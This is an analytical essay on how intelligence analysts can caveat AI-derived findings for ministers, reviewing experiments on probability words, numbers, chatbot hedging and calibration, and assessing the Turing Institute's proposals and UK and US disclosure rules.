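Neither cadets nor targeting personnel do a policymaker's job. The cadets were about 23 years old and had not yet commanded anyone. The officers in Lushenko's survey were much more senior, but they rated descriptions of systems and never had to accept or reject advice from one. All the participants answered alone, while a minister usually decides after a discussion in which one sceptical colleague can change the outcome.

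The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, but it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst. Neither distinction affected the young people in the comparison group. This suggests that a trained reader might look for evidence of how thoroughly an adviser has been tested. If policymakers could learn to read in the same way, a sentence about how the system had performed would matter more to them than the label "AI-enriched".

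Any statement about a system's testing would have to be true. In the aircraft task, chance decided whether each recommendation was correct, so the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and they gave its advice extra weight because of a description unrelated to its real error rate. A minister reading about a classifier's "rigorous testing" could do the same.

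## Experiments on words, numbers and other caveats

A minister who reads that a classifier has passed "rigorous testing" still doesn't know how often its flags are wrong. Analysts can add a caveat using words, numbers or an explanation, and the best choice depends on the caveat's purpose. Readers may prefer a caveat they misunderstand, or understand one and not act on it. For example, an official could ask for percentages, misread the one in the report, and then go ahead with their original plan.

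Some research on ordinary intelligence tested analysts and national security officials, but the experiments on AI's expressions of uncertainty tested mainly the public, so their findings apply less well to policymakers.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

On the Probability Yardstick, "likely" means a chance of 55% to 75%, but many readers interpret it differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* studied people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland. When asked to express "likely" as a percentage chance, 18% put it at 50% or less.

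The same reader can also interpret a probability word inconsistently. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked people for their best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant and for the lowest and highest values the words could cover, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the 41 intelligence analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent answers.

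Part of the problem is the official scales. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood evidence-based scales better than those then used by the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence. But even a good scale only helps readers who consult it, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers often ignore such guidelines.

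Printing the numerical range next to a probability word can reduce misinterpretation. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment that used a NATO probability scale. Their interpretations matched the scale significantly better when the text gave the numerical range, with or without the word, than when it gave the word alone.

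Irwin and Mandel also found that analysts and non-experts alike confuse probability with confidence, and numbers don't solve this problem. A confidence rating should change the width of the range the reader considers but leave its middle roughly where it was. For example, "likely" might mean 60% to 70% with high confidence and 45% to 85% with low confidence. Instead, the confidence rating moved participants' estimates more than it changed the width of their ranges. A minister who made this mistake with the crate of lathes might read "unlikely, with low confidence" as almost no chance, when low confidence means that the true chance could also be much higher than stated.

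### What readers prefer and what they notice

Most of the non-experts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers to words, while the analysts split about evenly. Most people in both groups considered numbers more informative, evidently including some of the analysts who preferred words. Ministers probably resemble the non-experts in that they read assessments but don't have to defend the figures in them.

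A reader who likes numbers may still not use them. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) examines how lay people handle a forecast that gives both a probability, such as a 10% chance of an attack within three months, and a supporting story. In a dissertation on the same subject, Dieckmann found that people who were good with numbers tended to use the probability, while people who were not relied more on the story. If the page about the lathes gave a 27% chance alongside a vivid account of the front company's owner, a minister who is uneasy with figures might remember the account and forget the probability.

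A numerical caveat can also fail to make readers see a claim as uncertain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, about 2,300 people read messages about either a present fact or a future one. Those who read about a present fact rated its uncertainty at 4.54 on average with a verbal caveat, 3.70 with a numerical one and 3.72 with none. The gap was smaller for future facts. This matters for intelligence because many findings concern the present, such as the destination of a crate already at the docks.

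Words have a different drawback. According to Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. For example, "unlikely" sounds like advice not to open the crate, even though a 27% chance is ample reason to open it.

Collins and Mandel also tested whether forecasters are more credible when they use numbers instead of words. Numbers did better when a low-probability forecast turned out to be wrong, and words did better when it turned out to be right. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

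### Do precise numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Many intelligence officials nevertheless believe that numbers are misleading. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate explained that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) drew three predictions from this worry. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who see them should either be more willing to support risky action or react more strongly in both directions, rating good prospects higher and bad ones lower. They should also be less willing to wait for more information.

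The researchers tested these predictions in August 2015 on 208 students at the US National War College and 199 at Air University. Of these students, 62% were serving American officers, at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel. Another 13% were foreign officers, and the rest were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. A further 1,458 members of the public took part online.

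The War College group and the public read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each scenario was randomly assigned to be optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, and to give its probabilities in words or percentages. In the neutral rescue, for instance, it was either "likely" or 65% probable that Islamic State was holding three aid workers at a particular compound in Syria. Both versions of the rescue included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and their support for waiting to learn more. The Air University group read only the neutral rescue.

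| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support with numbers instead of words |
|---|---|---|
| War College | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| War College | Neutral rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral rescue | −0.81 |
| Public | All | −0.45 |
| Public | Neutral rescue | −0.98 |

No scenario showed a reliable rise in support. Numbers didn't amplify reactions either. Their effect was largest in the neutral scenarios, where there was least to amplify. Numbers also made people more willing to wait. In the Air University group, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

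The effect is less general among officials than among the public. Across all nine combinations of scenario and outlook, the War College officials hardly responded to the format, and only the neutral rescue scenario produced a significant change. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. But a separate group of officials at Air University reacted to the same scenario in much the same way, so that finding is fairly solid.

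Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. Part of the reason may be that numbers can be multiplied. In the neutral rescue scenario, there was a 65% chance ("likely") that the hostages were at the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance ("very likely") of bringing them out alive. An officer who multiplies the two finds that the mission has only a 52% chance of success, and a failed raid would almost certainly lead Islamic State to kill the hostages. The words "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied this way, and both sound encouraging.

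Some of the caution among officers who saw numbers may also have come from the higher risk those numbers conveyed, rather than from the format. The researchers replaced each word with the midpoint of its range on a seven-step scale, so "unlikely" became 35%. Yet they cite an earlier review of research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Officers who read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians may therefore have pictured about half the risk that the other group saw. If so, this difference could have hidden a small illusion of rigour. A diagram beside the scenario showed the seven terms in order, which should have reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

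Numbers caused more problems for officials writing estimates than for those reading them. The War College officials also estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave estimates that were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who answered in words, and their error scores were 14% worse. The weakest estimators accounted for most of this gap, and there was no significant difference among the better half. Brief training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study involving 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements.

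### When the number comes from a machine

In the experiment, senior officers who saw percentages were no more willing to act than those who saw words, and sometimes they were much less willing. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that policymakers will trust a classifier's figure more than they should. An official who reads "27%" on the page about the lathes would probably be at least as willing to wait for more evidence as one who reads "unlikely".

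However, the percentages in the experiment were round numbers from human analysts, and in the rescue scenario they came with an explicit warning that they were subjective. A classifier's score of 0.914 looks like a measurement, and officials may treat it as one. Friedman and colleagues did not test this. A researcher could do so by giving officers the same page while varying whether the figure is attributed to an analyst or a classifier, and whether it is written as "about 27%" or "27.3%".

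A figure of 27% based on the agency's checks of several hundred past flags would deserve some extra authority over an analyst's hunch of 27%. The danger is greater when a number is sound but measures something other than the chance that a flag is right, as with the "90% accurate" classifier whose flags are right only 27% of the time. Calling that classifier "highly accurate" would mislead a minister just as badly, so experiments that compare words with numbers cannot tell us much about this mistake.

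### When a chatbot expresses doubt

Small changes in how a language model phrases doubt can affect how much people rely on its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") made people rely less on a model's wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an impersonal version, along the lines of "there is uncertainty, but...", worked less well. Intelligence reports are nearly always impersonal, so an analyst who puts a chatbot's "I'm not sure" into house style may turn it into the weaker form.

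Doubt makes readers more accurate only if it falls mainly on the findings that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer of the AI's suggestions, but did not make them more accurate. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and an official who can't tell them apart accepts 80% of each. If the model hedges every answer, the official might accept only 60% of each.

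| How the model hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 56 | 24 |
| On every answer | 42 | 18 |
| On 30 answers, 20 of them wrong | 59 | 19 |

If every answer is hedged, the official accepts six fewer errors but also 14 fewer correct findings. In the last row, the official accepts 90% of the answers without a hedge and half of those with one. This removes nearly as many errors, and the official accepts slightly more correct findings than before.

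A model's usual explanations are a poor guide to which of its answers to doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, were to be right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer.

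The people who read ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the models were. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, their ratings would be higher for the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

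Steyvers and colleagues had other participants read altered explanations, which came in three lengths and began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers responded strongly to this wording. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors. This is a problem for anyone who reads polished AI-written reports, because AI can easily make them longer.

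The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' ratings came closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer, their choices did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

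Unlike these participants, a minister can send a finding back and ask for more work, which makes recognising a doubtful answer much more useful. The lack of improvement in accuracy in this experiment therefore probably understates how much a well-matched caveat could help in government, provided there is time to ask.

A stated confidence level has to match the model's real accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on average, current models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Intelligence questions are often hard, so an analyst who asks a chatbot how sure it is and copies the answer into a report is likely to overstate the confidence the judgement deserves. Counting how often the system has been right on similar questions would be slower but much safer.

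The largest recent experiment suggests that caveats on chatbot answers have modest effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a high- or low-confidence label, others a figure of 85% or 30%, others source icons with or without hedged wording, and some no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. Research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* similarly found that a model's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence.

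Policymakers usually have to decide before they know whether a finding is true, so the small effect that Warren and colleagues measured before they revealed the answer is the more relevant one. A one-line caveat is therefore unlikely to change a minister's judgement much. A record of how the office's earlier AI-enriched findings turned out might have more effect.

### Showing where the doubt lies

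Some parts of a model's answer can be more reliable than others, so it seems natural to show readers which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tried this with 192 American graduates who had no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. The model's uncertainty appeared as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, shading on individual words, or not at all.

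None of the displays made people more accurate. They got 66% of the questions right with no display, and between 62% and 65% with the three displays. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. More worryingly, people clicked on a source link for 56% of questions when they saw no uncertainty information, but for only 32% when they saw a score for each step. They also made fewer web searches when they saw these scores. The researchers suggest that the scores made people feel they could judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

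The model generated the scores itself, and the researchers deliberately kept them even where they were overconfident, as such scores often are. More accurate scores might have helped, but analysts seldom know how reliable a model's uncertainty estimates are, and a detailed explanation of uncertainty can be mistaken for a check that someone has already done.

A common recommendation is to explain why a system is uncertain. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, reviewed research on uncertainty displays and concluded that people benefit most from such explanations. Their report is about analysts, but most of the experiments they cite tested other people. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories but had not begun when the report appeared. One study they cite, by Dhami and colleagues,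 compared words with visual displays in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the words, but they were inconsistent with every format.

A newer result casts some doubt on the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and the groups didn't differ in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they were paying attention to its level of uncertainty, but explaining the reason for that uncertainty didn't increase their confidence or reported reliance.

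Reasons may still matter to someone who can act on them. An analyst who learns that a model struggles with translated invoices can have a linguist read the original, but a participant in an experiment can do little with that information.

### One flag, five caveats

The flag on the crate of lathes has about a 27% chance of being right, because only 180 of the classifier's 670 flags were. An analyst could warn the minister in any of these ways:

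| Caveat | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare label | This finding draws on AI-enriched intelligence. |
| Words | It is unlikely that the flag is right. |
| Percentage | There is about a 27% chance that the flag is right. |
| Frequency | Of 100 such flags, about 27 are right. |
| List of error types | The classifier can confuse ordinary machine tools with controlled ones, depends on machine translation and learned from older cases. |

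The bare label is short and hard to misread because it contains so little information. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people in a focus group generally found concise statements easier to understand than complex ones. But a minister who sees only the label has to guess how often the classifier is right, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the guess would be near 27%.

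"Unlikely" is the correct term on the Yardstick, and it indicates that the probability is below 50%. The experiment on public trust also suggests that people notice doubt about present facts more readily when it is expressed in words than in numbers. But a typical reader would take "unlikely" to mean something closer to 16%, and might read it as advice to do nothing.

The percentage has the strongest supporting evidence. People interpret numerical ranges more consistently than words, most consider numbers more informative, and the officers studied by Friedman and colleagues did not become reckless when shown numbers. But readers may not know what the percentage measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took a chatbot's percentage to be the chance that its answer was right, while others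 took it to be the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. The sample is tiny, but a minister who reads "27% confidence" with no explanation could easily make the same mistakes. The analyst's wording, "a 27% chance that the flag is right", is less ambiguous.

A single percentage also doesn't show how confident the analyst is in it. If the false-alarm rate is uncertain, the minister should see a range instead, which could run from 8% to 65%.

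The frequency version shows what the analyst has counted. Its reputation comes from experiments in which people had to work out a probability themselves. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of people solved such a problem when given frequencies and 14% when given probabilities. In a second study with a less helpful set-up, the shares were 9% and 2%. An official checking the analyst's 27% would therefore probably do better with "180 of 200 real cases and 490 of 9,800 innocent ones" than with "90%, 5% and 2%". But most ministers will not redo the sum, and once the analyst has done it, much of this advantage disappears. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of this research, discusses the idea that frequencies mainly help people who are weak with numbers, since others can convert between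 formats in their heads.

The avalanche study is sometimes relevant as evidence on the other side. When people expressed "likely" as a frequency, their estimates were lower and more scattered, and more than half put it at 50% or less. But they were translating a word into a frequency, whereas the minister would be reading a frequency that the analyst had supplied. So neither line of research directly tests a sentence like "Of 100 such flags, about 27 are right." The sentence also goes out of date quickly. Once an independent intercepted message raises the chance to 79%, the record of flags in general no longer gives the chance for this crate.

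The list of error types is least useful to a minister because it doesn't show how often the errors happen, so it could describe an excellent classifier or a terrible one. When the European Food Safety Authority showed non-specialists a table of sources of uncertainty, with plus and minus signs for the direction of each, the whole group found it confusing and misread the signs as cancelling out. A long list could also make the finding seem more thoroughly researched, given how Steyvers and colleagues' participants responded to length. The list would be useful to an analyst or a customs officer, who could pull the original invoice and check the translation.

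Nobody appears to have tested all five versions against one another on officials. On present evidence, the best choice for the minister is a probability word with its number beside it, followed by a statement of what the number means: "It is unlikely (about 27%) that this consignment is bound for the missile programme. Of 100 such flags, about 27 are right." The list can go in a lower layer of the report, for the staff who will do the checking.

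## The Turing Institute's proposals for telling policymakers about AI

In their 2024 study, Hughes and colleagues recommend a rule for when to mention AI, a way of summarising how reliable a system is, and a programme of briefings, training and testing. These proposals address two problems that better wording for caveats can't fix: the analyst may decide that the minister doesn't need a caveat, and nobody may have measured how often the classifier is wrong. Most of the proposals are sensible, but the summary is weak because it leaves out information that determines how much a finding is worth.

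### How the scheme works

Hughes and colleagues don't want analysts to label every use of AI. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could overload a busy reader. They see a much stronger case for telling the reader when an error in the AI's output could invalidate the whole assessment. They ask PHIA to set the threshold for disclosure and to write a standard vocabulary for describing AI's limits.

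An analyst could apply such a threshold by removing the AI's output and seeing how far the judgement moves. In the lathe example, the classifier's flag and the independent message together gave a 79% chance that the crate was bound for the missile programme. The message alone would raise the chance from 2% to only about 17%. The judgement depends on the classifier, so the minister should know about it. This test also identifies uses of AI that look minor. If only software has translated the message, the judgement depends on the translation too, though few people would think of translation as analysis.

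The next step is to rate "statistical confidence", which combines a model's accuracy with its consistency over time. The rating helps the analyst choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement of analytical confidence. Hughes and colleagues do not specify how to weigh accuracy against consistency.

Ministers would read a main text that needs no technical knowledge, and anyone who wanted more could ask for an annex on the system's performance and limitations. Experts would offer a short, optional briefing before a meeting where a serious decision depends on AI-enriched intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would arrange these briefings, using the government's network of chief scientific advisers. Ministers, officials and their staff would also get introductory training in how AI works and how government tests it.

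Hughes and colleagues propose testing at two levels. A central programme would accredit systems that meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and whose known biases are documented. Each organisation would then use an accredited process to test whether a system suits a particular problem. The local test matters because flags from a classifier like the one in the lathe example are correct far less often when real cases are rare, and central accreditation would not show this.

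### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 ships, 100 of which are carrying weapons parts. Model A misses 50 of the 100 but raises no false alarms. Model B identifies all 100 but also wrongly flags 50 other ships.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
| Innocent ships left alone | 900 | 850 |
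| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of flags that are right | 100% | 67% |
| Share of unflagged ships carrying weapons parts | 5% | 0% |

Both models sort 950 ships correctly, so both are 95% accurate. If they have performed this way every year, they are also equally consistent, and an analyst who followed the scheme exactly would rate them the same. But model A's flags have been right every time, which justifies "almost certain", while model B's are right two times in three, which justifies only "likely".

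Model A would be more useful to a commander deciding whether to board a ship, while model B would better suit a port authority that must not let any weapons parts through and would accept searching 50 innocent ships. Accuracy cannot distinguish the models because it gives equal weight to a missed shipment and a needless search.

Consistency doesn't help either, and it can hide a change. If a model behaved like A last year and like B this year, its accuracy would be 95% in both years, even though a third of its flags were now wrong.

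The single rating also mixes two scales that British analysts try to keep separate, likelihood and confidence. How often a model's flags are right affects how likely the analyst should judge the event to be, while a steady record affects how confident the analyst can be in that judgement. Suppose a new model has been right nine times out of ten in a short trial, and an old one has been right two times out of three for a decade. Both might get a middling rating, but a flag from the new model warrants something like "highly likely, with low confidence", and a flag from the old one "likely, with high confidence". Readers already confuse likelihood with confidence, and merging the evidence for each would make the two harder to tell apart.

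### Leaving the detail to the analyst

One could reply that ministers don't need to know this. Hughes and colleagues say the analysts who write an assessment are responsible for evaluating a model's error rates and allowing for them. Under the scheme, those analysts can see the detailed measures as well as the rating. A competent analyst would notice that models A and B make different mistakes and write "almost certain" for one and "likely" for the other. The minister would then get the right judgement without knowing what a false-alarm rate is.

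That is a good reason to give ministers a plain sentence, but it doesn't justify the rating, since the analyst found the right words by ignoring it. The rating would matter most to someone with no other information. Hughes and colleagues describe technical detail shrinking at each stage of the intelligence process, so an analyst who gets a flag from another agency might see only "statistical confidence: high" and be unable to tell whether the flag came from a model like A or a model like B.

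Analysts can also be poor at absorbing the detail. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts who share them may spread an "illusion of understanding". The analyst in the Chinese ship episode knew exactly where the finding had come from and still sent it out. If only the analyst knows how a machine contributed, nobody who receives the finding later can catch that mistake.

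American analysts' habit of separating information from their own judgements might help. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a Harvard report by a serving US government analyst, applies this rule and the profession's other existing standards to AI. The distinction is easy to miss in a chatbot's answer. If a chatbot reports that a manifest lists vacuum pumps and adds that they are for a nuclear weapons programme, the second claim is an inference, just as it would be if an analyst made it, but it can look like information because the system has just processed the manifest.

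The rating is also harder to apply to chatbots. Developers can count a classifier's errors on a fixed task, but a general-purpose language model's accuracy varies with the task. It may read invoices almost perfectly and be very poor at guessing what the goods are for. The rating would be useful only if somebody had tested the model on questions much like the analyst's, and an analyst who thinks of a new question won't have such a test.

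Analysts could keep the simplicity that Hughes and colleagues want by rating the finding rather than the model. For a flag, the rating would be the share of similar flags that proved right in actual use. For a report that the system found nothing, it would be the share of unflagged cases that later proved real. A flag from Model B would then get about 67%, and the analyst could choose the Yardstick term directly. The confidence statement would cover the length and steadiness of the record. This would reduce the many measures to the few that the decision depends on.

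### Annexes and the readers who open them

The West Point cadets deferred to advisers described as well tested, which gives some support to the interviewee who feared that detail about a tool would make decision-makers rely on it too much. An annex that lists a model's tests but not how often it failed them could impress a minister in the same way.

This is partly a reason to choose the detail better. "Independent experts evaluated the model on two million records" makes a system sound good, but readers can better judge how far to trust it if they know that "one flag in three is wrong". Keeping the annex off the main page also reduces the risk, since most readers will never see it.

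But a busy minister will probably skip an annex that has to be requested, and Hughes and colleagues themselves describe decision-makers as short of time. Readers also won't know to ask for detail about an AI system if the main text doesn't mention one. In the Turing Institute's exercise, the officials who understood the technology already dominated parts of the discussion. If only they request annexes, the gap in knowledge between them and their colleagues will grow.

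The annex is still useful because a private secretary or scientific adviser can read ten pages and tell the minister the one thing that matters. Layering fails only when a fact that could change the decision is left to the annex. If a third of a system's flags are wrong, that belongs in the main text, while the origin of its training data can usually go in the annex for anyone who asks.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a more radical version. It argues that the finished document usually leaves out an analyst's alternative hypotheses and doubts about sources. If AI helped record each step, the product could become a searchable log of the analysis instead of a summary. Such a log would have helped in the ship episode, because an officer could have searched it for the source of the cargo identification and found a chatbot's answer. It would be much less useful to a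 minister with five minutes before a meeting, so somebody would still have to write the summary and decide which doubts to include.

### Covid-19 and the limits of a briefing

Hughes and colleagues conclude that senior decision-makers need some technical education. They point to Boris Johnson's trouble with statistics during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, a committee of experts, was giving the British government advice that often relied on epidemiological models.

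The comparison is close because a pandemic model and an intelligence classifier both give a minister uncertain figures about something urgent, and both depend on assumptions the minister can't check. Other European leaders reportedly had similar trouble, which suggests that Johnson's difficulties weren't just personal.

Johnson's experience is weaker evidence that briefings would work. He was advised by one of the country's leading scientists and a committee of experts, and still struggled. Ten minutes before a meeting is unlikely to achieve more. He might have understood even less without the help, and the Covid-19 inquiry heard recollections rather than the results of an experiment. But the Turing Institute's own exercise also suggests that expert help may not be enough. A technical expert was in the room throughout, which participants considered essential, yet one official still knew too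 little about AI to feel able to decide.

Holding the briefings shortly before a meeting should help ministers remember what the expert said. But a minister who first learns about false alarms at that point has no time to ask for another source or a better test. Because the briefings are optional, they may also mostly attract people who enjoy statistics and need them less, since anyone embarrassed by statistics can say they are too busy.

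Training has to be narrow for busy people to use it, like the two-minute training that helped officials in Friedman's study. An introduction to neural networks would take longer and probably help less than learning to ask, "When this system has flagged something before, how often was it right?" The same question applies to model A, model B and human sources.

Hughes and colleagues say the training for policymakers should "build their trust" in assessments that use AI. More trust might be an improvement for officials who reject every opaque system, but it would do harm in a minister who already believes any answer from a chatbot. A better measure of success would be whether trained ministers rely more on strong findings and less on weak ones, which a trainer could check by giving them examples of each.

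### When readers stop asking

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to seek less assurance as AI becomes familiar, so they suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. They also suggest giving more detail on a model's limitations if policymakers in general are sceptical of AI. Both suggestions tie the amount of explanation to how comfortable readers feel. But officials may seek less assurance only because they have got used to AI.

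The same prediction could come true for a harmless reason. Few ministers ask how a satellite camera works, because specialists have settled the question for them. If accreditation became equally routine, ministers could reasonably stop asking about classifiers, and the briefings would waste their time.

The briefings should therefore end only when the system's record justifies it. If investigators follow up 20 of a classifier's flags and find all of them correct, the classifier could still be wrong one time in ten, since a system with that error rate would get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. It takes 59 correct flags in a row to be 95% confident that at least 95% of a system's flags are right, and even that assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An opponent who learns how the classifier works can make future cases different. Hughes and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on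 AI systems outside their study, so their consistency measure doesn't address this risk.

An office could set such a figure in advance and end the briefings once the system reached it. It should resume them when the developers change the model or analysts use it on a new problem, even if everyone has become comfortable with the system.

### Whom the minister is trusting

Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. Sensing means collecting information, and sense-making means working out what it shows. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

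On this view, an AI system adds another link to an already long chain of delegation. The minister relies on an institution, the institution on an analyst, and the analyst on a tool. The minister normally accepts a confidence rating because they trust the institution. An AI label encourages the minister to judge the tool directly instead of relying on the institution and the analyst, even though the tool is the part of the chain they are least able to judge.

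This supports Hughes and colleagues' instinct to keep most technical detail away from ministers. A person who delegates sensibly looks at results and wants to know who is answerable when something goes wrong, but doesn't inspect every tool the delegate uses. A minister could check results with an annual record of how the office's judgements turned out, with the AI-enriched ones counted separately. Some participants in the study suggested using AI to estimate the accuracy of past key judgements, which would make such a record easier to produce, though people would need to check a sample.

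Trusting the institution has its own dangers, as the Iraq dossier showed. An institution's reputation also comes from past work. If human analysts earned that reputation over 20 years and a chatbot now drafts the judgements, it is a poor guide to the quality of those drafts, and readers may not know about the change.

The distinction between sensing and sense-making gives a reason to tell ministers whenever AI made the inference, even if an analyst agreed with it afterwards. Ministers delegate sense-making in the belief that a trained person will do it. In the ship episode, the chatbot did it by combining sources and concluding what the cargo was for. A classifier that finds ships in satellite images is doing a kind of sensing, and the office can count its mistakes. The classifier would need a mention only when the judgement depended on it.

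The line between using AI to find information and using it to interpret that information isn't always clear. Software that labels a vehicle in a photograph as a missile launcher has already interpreted the image. Still, a minister would want to treat "AI found these ships" differently from "AI concluded that these ships are preparing to attack", and the label "AI-enriched" alone fits both.

Of the study's larger proposals, accreditation gives grounds for trusting the tool, and training gives grounds for trusting analysts. The guidance from PHIA would give ministers a reason to trust the institution, because they would know that the decision to leave a report unlabelled followed a known rule and not just one analyst's discretion.

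### What Britain has adopted

The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ wrote a foreword welcoming the study, but didn't commit the government to its recommendations. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards, published eleven months later, don't mention AI, and PHIA does not appear to have published separate guidance on AI labels since. So no published British rule specifically requires analysts to tell a minister that AI contributed to a judgement.

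One existing rule comes close to requiring analysts to mention AI. Where appropriate, they "must" describe the strengths and weaknesses of the overall intelligence base. An analyst would find it hard to do that honestly for the crate of lathes without mentioning the classifier. But "where appropriate" leaves the decision to the analyst, who may regard the classifier as ordinary office software.

There may be further rules that are unpublished. PHIA lets individual organisations expand on its standards, and Hughes and colleagues mention detailed internal policies on AI within the intelligence agencies. Officials could also be receiving briefings and training that are not on the public record.

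Accreditation has at least a partial parallel in the work of the technology advisory panel at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the state's use of covert surveillance powers. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reports that the panel has produced an aid for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for a particular task, from the first idea to the use of the results. Like the local testing that Hughes and colleagues recommend, the aid covers the task as well as the system. However, it is mainly for judging whether using the model is justified, and it isn't a rule about what to tell the reader of an assessment.

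### What American readers must be told

At least for a while, the United States explicitly barred agencies from issuing reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let the reader recognise this. The rule came from the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which also presumed that using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence was "high impact". Agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, train their operators and guard against automation bias, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual safeguards for up to a year at a time.

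The word "solely" made the warning rule narrow. An analyst who weighed the classifier's flag against an intercepted message would have had no duty to mention the classifier, even though the judgement could not be supported without it. Hughes and colleagues' threshold would be more demanding here, because it depends on how much the AI influenced the conclusion rather than whether a person was involved.

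The framework was probably still in force when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in the spring of 2026. If so, it didn't help the commanders. The analyst may have broken the rule, or the report may have fallen outside it, since a person had asked the question and some of the underlying sources were genuine signals intelligence. The report may also have carried a warning that nobody noticed.

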